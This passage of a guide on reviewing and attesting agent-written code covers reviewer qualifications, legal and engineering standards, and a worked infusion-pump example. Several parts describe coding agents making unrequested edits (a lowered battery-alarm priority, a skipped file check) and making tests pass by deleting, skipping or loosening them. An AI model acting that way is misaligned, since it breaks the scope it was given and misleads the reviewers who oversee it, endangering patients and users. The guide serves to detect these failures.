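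For the build server, such a test might supply a corrupted file on the second attempt and show that the server now accepts it. A developer would find this result harder to overlook than one line in a long change. Someone still has to decide whether the new behaviour is intended.

RADAR's rules are a fair guide to which changes suit light review. Its AI reviewer treats formatting, comments, extra logging, new tests and the removal of dead code as safe, along with restructuring that leaves behaviour unchanged. RADAR excludes code that already requires additional review and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on corporate financial reporting. Removing dead code is the riskiest item on the safe list, because the staff at Rogers also thought they were tidying up. It belongs on the list only if a dependency map or similar tool shows that nothing uses the code.

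Light review can reasonably cover other small changes if a failure would be a nuisance at worst, somebody can quickly undo the change, and the author can explain everything it does. The bank's retry logic qualified when the developer requested it, but no longer did once the agent's code skipped the file check, because a tampered file could then get through the build server and into any software the bank releases. The developer can have the agent restore the check and correct the number of retries, then run the new version and attest to it. If there is some reason to keep skipping the check, the change should go to heavy review.

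## Who is qualified to attest

Whether someone is qualified to attest depends on the change and on what the attestation claims. Suppose an agent changes an infusion pump's software so that an alarm sounds when 10 ml is left in the bag. A firmware engineer could confirm that the alarm sounds at 10 ml, but might not know that this leaves nurses too little time to fetch a new bag. A nurse would see that problem, but couldn't tell whether the agent had also changed how long the alarm can stay silent. If the attestation claims both that the code meets its requirement and that the requirement is right, the engineer has to sign for the first claim and the nurse for the second.

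Seniority alone does not qualify an engineer to attest, because a senior engineer may know payment systems thoroughly but know nothing about infusion pumps. Amazon reportedly introduced a requirement for senior sign-off, though it denies having one.

### What to check about a person

An organisation can break qualification into seven parts and ask for evidence of each.

| The attester needs | What would prove it | What commonly passes for proof |
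|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain and its hazards | They can explain, unprompted, how this change could hurt someone and what would prevent it | A job title, or years at the company |
| Ability to read the code, or the evidence they rely on instead | They can explain an unfamiliar part of the change and predict what an edit to it would do | A degree, or a long list of merged changes |
| Knowledge of how coding agents fail | They find planted agent errors, such as an unrequested edit or a test that repeats a misreading | Daily use of an agent |
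| Access to the intent and the evidence | They have the original request and the test results, and can question whoever made the request | A summary that the agent wrote |
| Time | The schedule includes hours for review and limits how many changes one person takes on | A policy telling reviewers to be thorough |
| Authority to refuse | They have refused changes before, the refusals held, and their careers did not suffer | A "reject" button |
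| Independence | Records show who prompted, reviewed and approved the change, and whom each of them reports to | Two different names on the approval |

Domain knowledge and coding skill often belong to different people. For example, an operator without software training has built a healthcare platform with agents. Someone who can't read code may still be able to attest based on tests, but only if they can judge those tests. For the pump, they would need to notice that no test covers a slow delivery rate.

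People who know that agents make mistakes can't necessarily find the mistakes. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a study of how experience shapes work with AI-written code, describes a "perception–action gap", in which people may recognise the limits of the code but lack the skill to address them. It recommends teaching the evaluation of AI-generated code as a separate skill. A training course that only warns people about agents would not close the gap.

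Time and authority depend more on the employer than on the attester. Mondaq gives the example of a reviewer who can technically reject an output but has several hundred items to clear by the end of the day. The FDA's demand for an authorised human reviewer in one part of medicine would not by itself prevent this, since an authorised reviewer can still have no time. A reviewer's record of refusals is useful evidence, but a record with none is ambiguous, because the changes may all have been good or the reviewer may have learned that refusing is pointless.

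### What EU law asks of human overseers

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It does not require an examination or a minimum amount of experience.

Under a matching duty in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must design it so that overseers can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration,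 border control and asylum.

These articles govern the use of high-risk AI systems, which coding agents generally are not. The engineering blog tianpan.co gives the same interpretation of the Act, but adds that a tool for ranking developers or allocating their tasks would count as high-risk. If the bank used an AI system to score loan applicants, it would need a competent person to oversee the scoring. Neither article specifies who must review code that an agent wrote for the scoring system.

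The duties are also not yet in force. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law covers. A company could still use the list for its own attesters. The list is sensible, although it covers independence only in the biometric case.

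### Whether working through AI erodes the skill

An attester who was qualified last year may have written very little code since. Several experiments in 2026 tested how having AI do the work affects people's understanding and skill.

Anthropic ran a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior software engineers built two features with Trio, a Python library new to them, and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used an AI assistant to build the features averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it had little to gain from a result unfavourable to AI assistance.

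The gap was widest on debugging questions, and debugging is close to what a reviewer does. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned to debug because they hit more errors and had to resolve them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, the academic paper on the experiment, also reports that the AI group was weaker at reading code and understanding concepts.

How engineers used the assistant may matter a good deal. The four who delegated everything to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. The groups are tiny and the engineers chose how to work, so this possible pattern doesn't establish that delegating caused the lower scores.

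In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game resembling noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When asked to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the agent group's better starting code.

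Among students who used the agent, those with more background knowledge of web programming understood their code better, but novices' code was as accurate as experts' code. A long list of merged changes is therefore poor evidence of a reviewer's ability, because reviewers who submit equally good changes could differ greatly in how well they understand them.

Students who read the agent's edits and accepted them file by file averaged 78% on the questions, which was still below the chatbot group's average. Those who let edits through by typing the next prompt averaged 62%. But these two groups had only seven and six students, respectively, and the first group also knew more to begin with.

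A professional who has to sign might read more carefully than these students, who did not know they would be asked questions afterward. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. A newer agent might improve understanding by writing clearer code, or reduce it by making much larger changes. The students did notice that they understood less, and their ratings of their own understanding correlated with their scores, so an author who admits to not really understanding a change is probably right.

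Studies outside programming have found similar results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI help improved their results at first, but once it was removed they did worse and gave up more readily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who asked for AI help also did worse after losing it. This evidence is weaker, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

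These experiments show that people learn less, or understand a particular piece of work less well, when AI does more of it. None of them followed experienced reviewers over months or years, so it remains unclear whether an engineer with twenty years of debugging experience loses the skill by approving agents' changes. The more immediate risk is probably that junior engineers never acquire the skill, since a company will need some of them as attesters later.

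A simple precaution is to have attesters regularly diagnose a real fault without an agent. This gives them practice and provides their employer with recent evidence of their skill.

### Responsible charge in professional engineering

In the United States, a licensed engineer may seal plans for a bridge or a water system only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. Most software developers hold no engineering licence, so the rule doesn't bind them, but it long predates coding agents and is a well-developed account of signing for work that one directed but someone else drafted.

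*Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers, requires the engineer to be actively engaged "from conception to completion". The engineer must make the engineering decisions personally, or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without having taken part in the design, does not qualify.

Some states turn this into criteria that are easier to check. North Carolina's transport department lists that state's criteria in an ethics programme (NCDOT, 2026). The engineer must have the authority to change or reject work both while it is in progress and at the end, know the work's limits and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. The last criterion would make a good test of whether a developer is ready to sign for software. Before the developer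 signs for the build server's retry logic, a colleague could ask them to explain, without consulting the agent, why it retries three times and what happens if the third attempt fails.

NSPE's ethics board applied the idea to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. An environmental engineer used one AI tool to draft a report and another to draft design documents for groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the designs only a cursory review. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the designs, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

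The board accepted that the engineer had been in control of the report, but criticised the engineer for giving the client's private information to the AI tool without permission and for leaving out technical citations. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the designs and that sealing them was unethical. It also held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work.

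The engineer had several years' experience and strong technical skills, and the board did not consider them incompetent in general. However, the engineer had lost the mentor who used to check their work and had never used the AI tool. Whether someone's qualifications are adequate may therefore depend on whether they have a colleague's support.

The board compared directing an AI to directing an intern: the engineer sets the constraints, challenges the proposals, and accepts the result only after understanding it. By this standard, a developer has a weak claim to responsible charge after typing one sentence and reading the finished change, and a much stronger one after writing out the constraints, correcting the agent's plan, and rejecting its first approach. The comparison has limits, since an intern learns from being corrected.

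### Who the author is when an agent wrote the code

Responsible charge requires the signer to be closely involved in the work, while rules on independent review require the reviewer to be independent of it. One person can't fully satisfy both, so high-risk work needs signatures from both someone who directed it and someone who did not.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, has a rule of the second kind. WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software* reproduces it from version 4.0.1. The reviewer must be someone other than the "originating code author" and must know code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must also approve the change before release. Someone with formal responsibility for releases can count as management, provided they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

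The rule does not specify who the originating author is when an agent wrote the code. If the agent is the author, the developer who prompted it could act as the reviewer, and two people would be enough to release a change. If the developer is the author, someone else must review the change, and a third person must release it unless a manager approves it in some other capacity.

Treating the developer as the author fits the rule's purpose better, because the second reader is there to catch errors the author overlooked, including any in the developer's own request. PCI SSC's *AI Principles*, guidance from the council that maintains the standard, supports this reading but does not settle it. It says that an AI system cannot take on responsibility or give management approval, and that one person must be accountable for what the system does.

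The person who prompted the agent should review the result, but that review should not count as independent, and it is enough only in the light lane.

A reviewer can also become an author during the review. Suppose the bank's reviewer finds a rounding error in the loan calculator and has an agent rewrite the function. The reviewer has now directed part of the change, so someone else must check that part. This is easy to miss because the approval page still shows two names. What each person did also matters. Tianpan.co describes a developer who finds an agent's code plausible and a colleague who then approves it, so the log records two reviews even though neither person worked through the logic.

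The PCI DSS rule applies only to manual reviews, and the standard also allows automated ones, so a company could avoid the question of authorship by automating the review. The council's AI guidance advises against automating the whole path from writing code to deploying it, but it is not binding.

### How separate the reviewer must be

Safety standards grade independence in more detail. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic safety in road vehicles, has four grades, I0 to I3. 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated Chinese engineering article, explains the grades in the 2018 edition. The required grade depends on the type of check and gets stricter as the vehicle function's integrity level rises.

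| Rule | What it covers | Who may do the check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, I0 | Checks on safety work for road vehicles | The check is advisable; anyone who does it must be a different person from the one who produced the work |
| ISO 26262, I1 | The same | A different person, and the check is required |
| ISO 26262, I2 | The same | Someone from a different team, who does not report to the same direct superior |
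| ISO 26262, I3 | The same | Someone from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release |
| IEC 61508 | Assessment of electronic safety systems across industries | An independent person, department or organisation, with more separation at higher integrity levels |
| IEEE 1012 | Independent verification and validation of systems and software | People who did not develop it (technical independence), under separate management (managerial), with a budget the developers do not control (financial) |
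| PCI DSS 6.2.3.1 | Manual review of custom payment software before release | Someone other than the author, with knowledge of code review and secure coding; management also approves |

In ISO 26262, the grades apply to formal checks on the main safety documents, the development process and whether the product achieves safety. Neither these grades nor the IEC ones apply to every pull request. A carmaker could meet the strictest grade for the formal checks and still let two people from the same team review each day's code.

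The grades of independence mostly address pressure on the reviewer. A reviewer who reports to the same manager as the author may find it hard to delay that manager's release, and a reviewer whose budget the project controls may find it harder still. But even an assessor from another company may overlook the same things as the developer if they start from the agent's summary. Technical independence in IEEE 1012 comes closest to addressing this, because the outside team has to form its own view of the problem and of how the system solves it.

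### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of defects. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss a given defect 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). Out of 100 defects, one reviewer would miss 30 and the pair would miss 9, so the second reviewer catches 21 more.

Now suppose both reviewers rely on the same agent-written summary, which causes both to miss the same 20 of the 100 defects. Each also misses one in eight of the other 80, or 10, for a total of 30, as before. But together they miss those 20 plus about 1 of the other 80 (80 × 1/8 × 1/8), or about 21, so the second reviewer catches only about 9 that the first missed. A company that tested its reviewers one at a time would see no difference between the two situations.

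More generally, if each reviewer misses a share *p* of the defects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the pair misses *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 30%, the pair misses 9% of the defects when ρ is 0 and 30% when ρ is 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed. In the example with the shared summary, ρ is about 0.58.

Some correlation is likely even without a summary, because some defects are harder for everyone to see. If each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of the defects and 50% of the harder half, each misses 30% overall and the pair misses 13%. The 9% figure is therefore too low for two reviewers with similar backgrounds.

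Shared material seems to lead reviewers to the same parts of the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) had 29 developers review programs, some starting from a review by ChatGPT and some unaided. The unaided developers commented on widely varying parts of the code, and that variation makes a second reviewer worth having. Those given the ChatGPT review mostly looked where it pointed, kept 89% of the issues it raised, and found no more high-severity problems than the unaided developers.

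One remedy is to let reviewers read the code before any summary. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared an assistant that summarised a change first with one that only answered reviewers' questions. The question-only design was partly a response to earlier findings that highlighted lines can make reviewers miss other areas. The second reviewer could write down their own concerns before opening the agent's summary, but they still need the original request from the start.

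Two reviewers who know different things can together miss even fewer than 9% of defects. Suppose half the defects are coding errors and half are mistakes about how people use the device. A firmware engineer misses 5% of the first kind and 55% of the second, and a clinical specialist does the reverse. Each misses 30% overall, but if their errors are independent within each kind, the pair misses 0.05 × 0.55 of each, or just under 3%. These rates are invented, and few real reviewers would complement each other this well. Still, for the pump alarm, someone who has worked on a ward would probably add more than a second firmware engineer.

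## Heavy review step by step

In a heavy review, a qualified reviewer checks a change against an approved list of requirements, one at a time, and records the evidence for each. The example here is an invented change to an infusion pump's software. When something blocks the tube between a pump and a patient, pressure builds up, and the patient may get a sudden dose when the blockage clears. The maker wants the pump to stop within 2 seconds once the pressure has stayed above a limit for 500 milliseconds. The half-second wait keeps the pump running through brief spikes, such as when the patient bends an arm. The sensor takes 100 pressure samples a second, so the software should wait for 50 in a row above the limit.

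The agent's code waits for 500 samples, which takes 5 seconds. The agent also wrote tests that expect 500, and they all pass. In the same change, it lowered the low-battery alarm from high to medium priority, which nobody had mentioned.

| Step | Evidence that is enough | If it is missing | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the approved intent | A numbered list with a version, a date and the approvers' names | Stop until the people who want the change have written and approved one | Two people read an item differently, or the list repeats the agent's description |
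| 2. Check each item | The code that meets the item, and a run that shows it working | Treat the item as unmet | The code differs from what the reviewer worked out beforehand |
| 3. Look for additions | A match between every edit and an item on the list | If there are too many edits to match, send the change back in smaller parts | An edit is left over |
| 4. Check existing safety constraints | For each constraint the change could affect, a test on this version or a reason why it still holds | Ask whoever owns the hazard study | A limit, priority or timeout has moved and the hazard study has not |
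| 5. Trace the code | Links between requirements and code, in both directions, that a person has checked | Have the developer supply the link or remove the code | Code has no requirement, or a requirement has no code |
| 6. Check where the tests came from | Expected results that someone can work out from the requirement alone | Write at least one new test for each item | The tests take their expected results from the code |
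| 7. Look for weakened checks | A run of the old, unedited tests on the new code, with a reason for every failure | Treat each edited test as a change to a requirement | Skipped tests, wider tolerances, silenced warnings |
| 8. Justify dependencies and permissions | A before-and-after list, with a reason and an owner for each addition | Remove the addition | The build downloads something new, or a component gains access |

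The reviewer then accepts the change, accepts it with stated limits, or rejects it. A serious fault found early is reason enough to reject, but finishing the list lets the developer fix everything in one round.

### The source-code checklist in DO-178C

Reviewers of aircraft software have long worked from a similar list. DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, sets out its objectives in tables, and Table A-5 covers verifying the outputs of coding and integration (*Beyond Tradition*, 2023). A pump maker does not have to follow an aviation standard, but the table is a useful guide to what a reviewer should look for in source code. The objectives below come from *Summary of contributions to DO-178C/ED-12C objectives*, a guide by AdaCore, which sells tools for this work.

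| Objective in Table A-5 | In plain words | What an agent-written change adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Source code complies with low-level requirements | The code does what the detailed requirements demand | Find out who wrote those requirements, because the agent may have written them too |
| 2. Source code complies with the software architecture | Components exchange data and call each other only as the design allows | Look for shortcuts between components, which can work in every test |
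| 3. Source code is verifiable | People can test the code as it stands, without altering it | Look for code that behaves differently when a test is running |
| 4. Source code conforms to standards | The code follows the project's coding rules | Look for comments or settings that switch a rule off |
| 5. Source code is traceable to low-level requirements | Every part of the code is there because of a requirement | Trace each edit, since an unrequested one can sit inside a function that already has a requirement |
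| 6. Source code is accurate and consistent | The calculations are right, and the code does not crash, run out of memory or take too long | Check units and conversions, where a wrong number can look right |
| 7. Output of software integration is complete and correct | The build has put the right parts together | Check that the build used the reviewed version and pulled in nothing new |
| 8. Parameter data file is complete and correct | The settings that the program loads have the right values | Compare every value with the last release, because an agent may edit settings along with code |
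| 9. Verification of the parameter data file is achieved | Someone has checked all of those settings | Check the values against the requirement, because a test that reads the same file will agree with any value |

Tools can check some of this, such as the coding rules. But in a conventional project with requirements in ordinary language, people still have to check at least 29 of the standard's 31 review and analysis objectives, according to AdaCore's *A Fresh Take on DO-178C Software Reviews* (2024).

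The term "low-level" in objectives 1 and 5 is important when an agent is involved. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that high-level requirements describe how the complete software should behave, and low-level requirements describe what each component should do. The pump's high-level requirement is the rule about stopping within 2 seconds. A low-level requirement for the pressure monitor would be to signal a blockage after 50 consecutive samples above the limit.

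If the agent also wrote the low-level requirement and put 500 in it, the code would meet objective 1. The mistake would be in the step from the high-level requirement to the low-level one, which DO-178C covers in a different table. A reviewer who uses only Table A-5 could miss it, so they should follow the requirements upward until they reach one that a person approved.

Even that requirement may be wrong. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the reasoning behind DO-178C as a formal argument. They found that the standard depends on system requirements that come from outside it. A team can therefore follow the standard and still correctly implement bad requirements. Heavy review has to begin before the checks in Table A-5, by asking who approved the intent.

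Engineers have applied these objectives to machine-written code before. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) uses Table A-5 for both hand-written code and code that a tool generates from design models. However, such a tool translates a model that engineers have already checked. A coding agent usually has to interpret prose, so its reviewer has more to check.

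### Fix the intent before opening the code

The people who want the change should approve a short, numbered list of what it must do. For the pump, version 3 of the list might contain:

1. Once the pressure has stayed above the limit for 500 milliseconds, the pump stops within 2 seconds.
2. A shorter rise in pressure does not stop the pump.
3. Everything else about the pump stays the same.

The first item names the trigger, how long the trigger must last, and what must then happen. AdaCore uses the same pattern in a sample requirement. A clinical specialist should have approved the times.

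Before opening the code, the reviewer works out what it should contain. Half a second at 100 samples a second is 50 samples, so the reviewer writes down "50". The pump then has 2 more seconds to stop, so it must stop within 2.5 seconds of the pressure rising. These notes take a minute to write and are the best protection against the agent's main mistake. Someone who opens the code first may see 500 where it should have 50, find "500 milliseconds" in the requirement, and think the two match.

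Working through the numbers can also expose gaps in the list. The sensor may take its first high reading up to 10 milliseconds after the pressure rises, so the fiftieth comes 490 to 500 milliseconds after the rise begins. A rise lasting 495 milliseconds could therefore stop the pump, which strictly breaks item 2. Nobody is likely to mind, but the list should allow a tolerance of one sample so that the developer and the reviewer don't have to argue about it.

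Other gaps are more dangerous. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025) built software that keeps drones from hitting other aircraft. They turned the requirements into a formal model before writing any code. An automated check of the model found a case where the drone detected a threat but did nothing to avoid it, because one requirement did not specify when an avoiding manoeuvre should start. They corrected the requirements, and a reviewer who had not drafted them then completed a checklist. The checklist records the date, the reviewer's name and role, and the exact version of the 16 requirements under review.

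When no written intent exists, the reviewer should not infer one from the code or the agent's summary. A reviewer who did so would conclude that the pump was supposed to wait for 500 samples, and then confirm that it does.

### Check each item, then look for what nobody asked for

The reviewer now opens the code and finds that it compares the sample count with 500 instead of the 50 given in the note. At 100 samples a second, the pump would keep pushing fluid against the blockage for at least 5 seconds, twice the limit in the list, so the code fails item 1. It meets item 2, since a brief spike doesn't stop the pump, and a reviewer who tried only brief spikes would find nothing wrong.

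A programming language can help to prevent this kind of mistake. In Ada, as AdaCore shows, a programmer can define miles and kilometres as separate types, and the compiler then rejects code that stores a distance in kilometres as a distance in miles. The pump's developers could do the same for milliseconds and samples. But if the agent types a bare 500 where the program expects a number of samples, the compiler cannot detect that the 500 was originally in milliseconds.

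Checking the items does not reveal the alarm change, because no item mentions the alarm. To find it, the reviewer has to start from the edits and write down which item each one serves, including deletions and edits to settings, tests and build files. An automated drift score may point to some unrequested edits, but even when the score is low, the reviewer still has to check every edit. Most of the pump edits serve item 1 or item 2. The edit to the low-battery alarm serves neither, and it breaks item 3.

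At this point, the reviewer's job is to find out whether anyone approved the alarm edit. Nobody did, so it should come out, even if the reviewer thinks it is sensible because two high-priority alarms at once could confuse a nurse. DO-178C lets a team add a "derived" requirement, one that does not come directly from a higher-level requirement, but Holloway and Graydon stress that it must go to a separate safety assessment. If the pump's developers want a quieter battery alarm, they can propose it to the people who study the pump's hazards.

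### Existing safety constraints and traces

An approved change can still break an existing protection, so the reviewer needs the hazard study, which lists how each part of the pump could fail, what would follow, and what prevents it. Zrelli and colleagues made such a list for their drone, with entries like detecting other aircraft too late. A pump maker's list would include detecting a blockage too late, so the 5-second wait should alarm the reviewer here too.

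The hazard study also shows that the battery alarm has high priority because someone has to reach the pump before it shuts down. If the alarm had medium priority, a nurse might finish another task first. The reviewer now knows that the edit is dangerous as well as unapproved.

Some constraints matter even though neither of the agent's mistakes involves them. If the sensor fails and stops sending samples, the count will never reach 50, so the pump needs another rule for that case. Because the agent edited the code that reads the sensor, the reviewer should disconnect the sensor on a test pump to see whether that rule still works. The new check runs 100 times a second, so each run must finish within 10 milliseconds, minus the time the pump's other tasks need. *Relation to safety standards*, by the analysis-tool vendor AbsInt, includes worst-case running time and stack memory use under accuracy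 and consistency, objective 6 in Table A-5.

Tracing records which requirement each piece of code is meant to meet. Under DO-178C, each segment of code must trace to its low-level requirement, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes. Reviewers can follow the links from requirements to code to check whether anything is missing, and from code to requirements to check whether the program does anything undocumented.

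A careless trace could miss both of the agent's faults. The pressure check links correctly to item 1, even though it waits ten times too long, because a link shows only what the code is for. The alarm edit is easy to miss if a project links whole functions to requirements, because the function that sets alarm priorities has had a valid requirement for years and its link still looks valid after the edit. Zrelli and colleagues also linked functions, but for code they adjusted by hand, they linked each modification to its requirement as well. The pump's reviewer needs links that detailed. If the agent produced the links, a person should open both ends of each one that concerns a safety function.

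### Tests that share the code's mistake

The agent's tests send 499 high samples and check that the pump keeps running, then send one more and check that it stops. The tests pass because they rest on the same misreading as the code, that 500 milliseconds means 500 samples. Rerunning the tests, or writing more of them in the same way, would not reveal the fault.

Tests written by a language model can enforce a fault instead of revealing it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects, using faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for each faulty change without seeing the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests enforced the fault, passing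 on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

In ordinary use, the results would probably be worse. Test-generating tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they repair or discard failing tests, including those that fail because they reveal a fault in the code. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them.

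Tests that enforce a fault also tend to last. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still passed only on the faulty code. A year later, an engineer who corrected the pump's wait to 50 samples would see the agent's test fail and might conclude that the correction had broken something. These results show that a model can readily mistake what the code does for what it should do. The planted faults were small, artificial and chosen because existing tests missed them, so the percentages do not measure how often agents' tests enforce real faults.

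More thorough tests do not solve this problem if their expected results are wrong. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, had language models write both programs and tests. The test sets met common measures of thoroughness, such as running every line of the program. On average, they made the program misbehave for 32% to 39% of the faults, depending on the measure, but detected only about 1% to 2%. For the rest of the faults that caused misbehaviour, the tests passed anyway. A pump test could miss a fault in the same way if it held the pressure high for 6 seconds and its expected result was that the pump stops after 5.

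These figures are for 6,066 hard faults. Hamidi and colleagues had already removed 43,272 of 73,785 faulty programs because almost any test would reveal their faults. So ordinary tests catch many of a model's mistakes, and a reviewer's time is better spent on the ones that remain.

High test coverage, meaning that the tests run most of the code, is weak evidence by itself. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, Romanski, a certification specialist, criticises companies that measure coverage while the system is still starting up, since startup alone may run half the code. For the most critical software, his company counts only coverage from tests of the low-level requirements.

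One remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes the expected results. Yet of the 20 model-based approaches reviewed in *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 60% gave the model the code under test and 30% gave it a specification. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested the remedy on ten real bugs by having five models write expected results from a plain-language requirement alone. The results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But the researchers had written each requirement by hand after studying the fix, so it was probably clear on the point the bug concerned. When Hamidi and colleagues had models write expected results from the task description, detection improved by only around 6.6% on average. They conclude that people still need to check expected results.

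For the pump, the reviewer can write three tests from the approved list:

| Test | What should happen | What the agent's code does |
|---|---|---|
| The pressure is high for 0.4 seconds, then normal | The pump keeps running | Keeps running (pass) |
| The pressure is high for 0.4 seconds, normal for 0.1 seconds, then high for 0.4 seconds | The pump keeps running | Keeps running (pass) |
| The pressure rises and stays high | The pump has stopped 2.5 seconds after the rise | Still running (fail) |

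Only the third test catches the fault, because it measures the result in seconds, as the requirement does. A test that counts samples needs the same conversion as the code and can repeat the same mistake. The simulated sensor must also run at the real sensor's rate, taken from the manufacturer's data sheet. If the agent wrote a simulation that delivers 1,000 samples a second, 500 samples would take half a second and the third test would pass despite the fault.

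Once the developer has corrected the wait, the reviewer can put 500 back temporarily and confirm that the third test fails.

None of these tests would catch the alarm edit, because they concern only pressure.

### Weakened checks, new dependencies and new permissions

An agent that works until the tests pass can make them pass by correcting the code or by loosening the tests. It might delete a failing test, mark it to be skipped, widen a tolerance, or replace the expected result with whatever the code now produces. The simplest safeguard is to run the tests from the last approved version, unedited, on the new code. Each failure should then have an approved item on the list that explains it.

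The pump's old tests all pass, and the agent didn't change them, but none of them checks the battery alarm's priority. The reviewer should ask for a test that does, since the hazard study depends on that alarm. If such a test had existed, the agent might have changed its expected priority from high to medium. That edit would have changed a safety requirement but looked like routine maintenance.

An agent is sometimes right to change an old test. The test may have enforced a fault, like the ones Charoosaei and colleagues describe, and so has to change when someone corrects the code. The reviewer should decide from the requirement whether the code or the test is wrong, and not assume that the older one is right.

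Automated checks other than tests need the same care. Zrelli and colleagues ran a tool that checks C code against a common set of coding rules, then corrected the violations it found and reran it until none remained. An agent could produce an equally clean report by making the tool ignore the violations. The reviewer should therefore compare the tool's settings, and any code comments that suppress its warnings, with those in the last approved version.

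New dependencies are other people's software that the change brings in. Mandl and Mandl cite research showing that models sometimes invent the names of software packages. An attacker could publish a malicious package under an invented name and wait for a project to install it. For each new package, the reviewer should confirm that it exists, that its publisher is known, that the project specifies an exact version, and that someone will keep it up to date. If the agent added a whole library to do what ten lines of code could do, writing those lines is often safer.

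Permissions need two checks, one on the software and one on the agent. The software may have gained access to a network, a file or a device. The agent may have been able to edit things that its task did not require. Mandl and Mandl propose controlling this with permission limits, logs and human approval. The pump change adds no package, and the software reads only a sensor that it already read, so the reviewer records "none" for new packages and new software access. But the agent had write access to the alarm settings while working on a pressure check. Removing that access for the next task would prevent another edit of this kind.

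### Why the agent's explanation comes last

Suppose the agent's explanation states that the pump now stops "after the required 500 ms", and that a quieter battery alarm keeps two alarms from competing. A reviewer who read these reasonable-sounding statements first would probably see the 500 in the code and feel reassured, and might consider the alarm edit settled.

There is some evidence that what reviewers see first affects what they find. In the 2024 experiment, developers who started from a ChatGPT review mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. Lahiri reports a small study that offers some support for having reviewers consider the intent first. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-written code, and some of the time a tool first asked them to approve or reject examples of what the program should do. If the request was to find the elements that two lists share, the tool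 might ask whether a number that appears twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. The developers judged the code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. However, the tool also used their answers to discard wrong versions of the code, so the improvement may not have come from thinking about the intent first.

Neither study compared reviewers who read the same material in different orders, and there are reasonable arguments against this order. Reading unfamiliar code without an explanation is slow, and a reviewer may mistake a deliberate workaround for an error. Starting from a list of intended behaviour can also narrow the reviewer's attention to the items on it. Someone who opened the code without a list might have noticed the alarm edit sooner.

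On balance, it seems better for heavy review to start with the intent and leave the agent's explanation until last. Reviewers cannot forget the explanation once they have read it, and a missed fault does far more harm than an extra hour of reading. Going through every edit corrects for the narrow list. Reviewers who are lost in the code can use a design diagram that predates the change, or ask a factual question, such as where the program calls a function, without reading the agent's case for its work.

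Reading the explanation last also makes it more useful, because the reviewer can compare it with their own findings. If it leaves out an edit, the reviewer has reason to recheck the rest of the change. In the pump example, the agent's explanation equates 500 samples with 500 milliseconds, which would be right for a sensor that takes 1,000 samples a second. The agent seems to have assumed the wrong rate, so the reviewer should look for other timings in the change that depend on that rate.

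### Accept, reject, or accept with stated limits

The pump's reviewer should reject the change. The record should give reasons that someone else can check. Item 1 fails because the pump is still running 2.5 seconds after the pressure rises, and item 3 fails because the battery alarm has a lower priority than before. The developer is responsible for the repair, because a reviewer who directs it becomes one of its authors.

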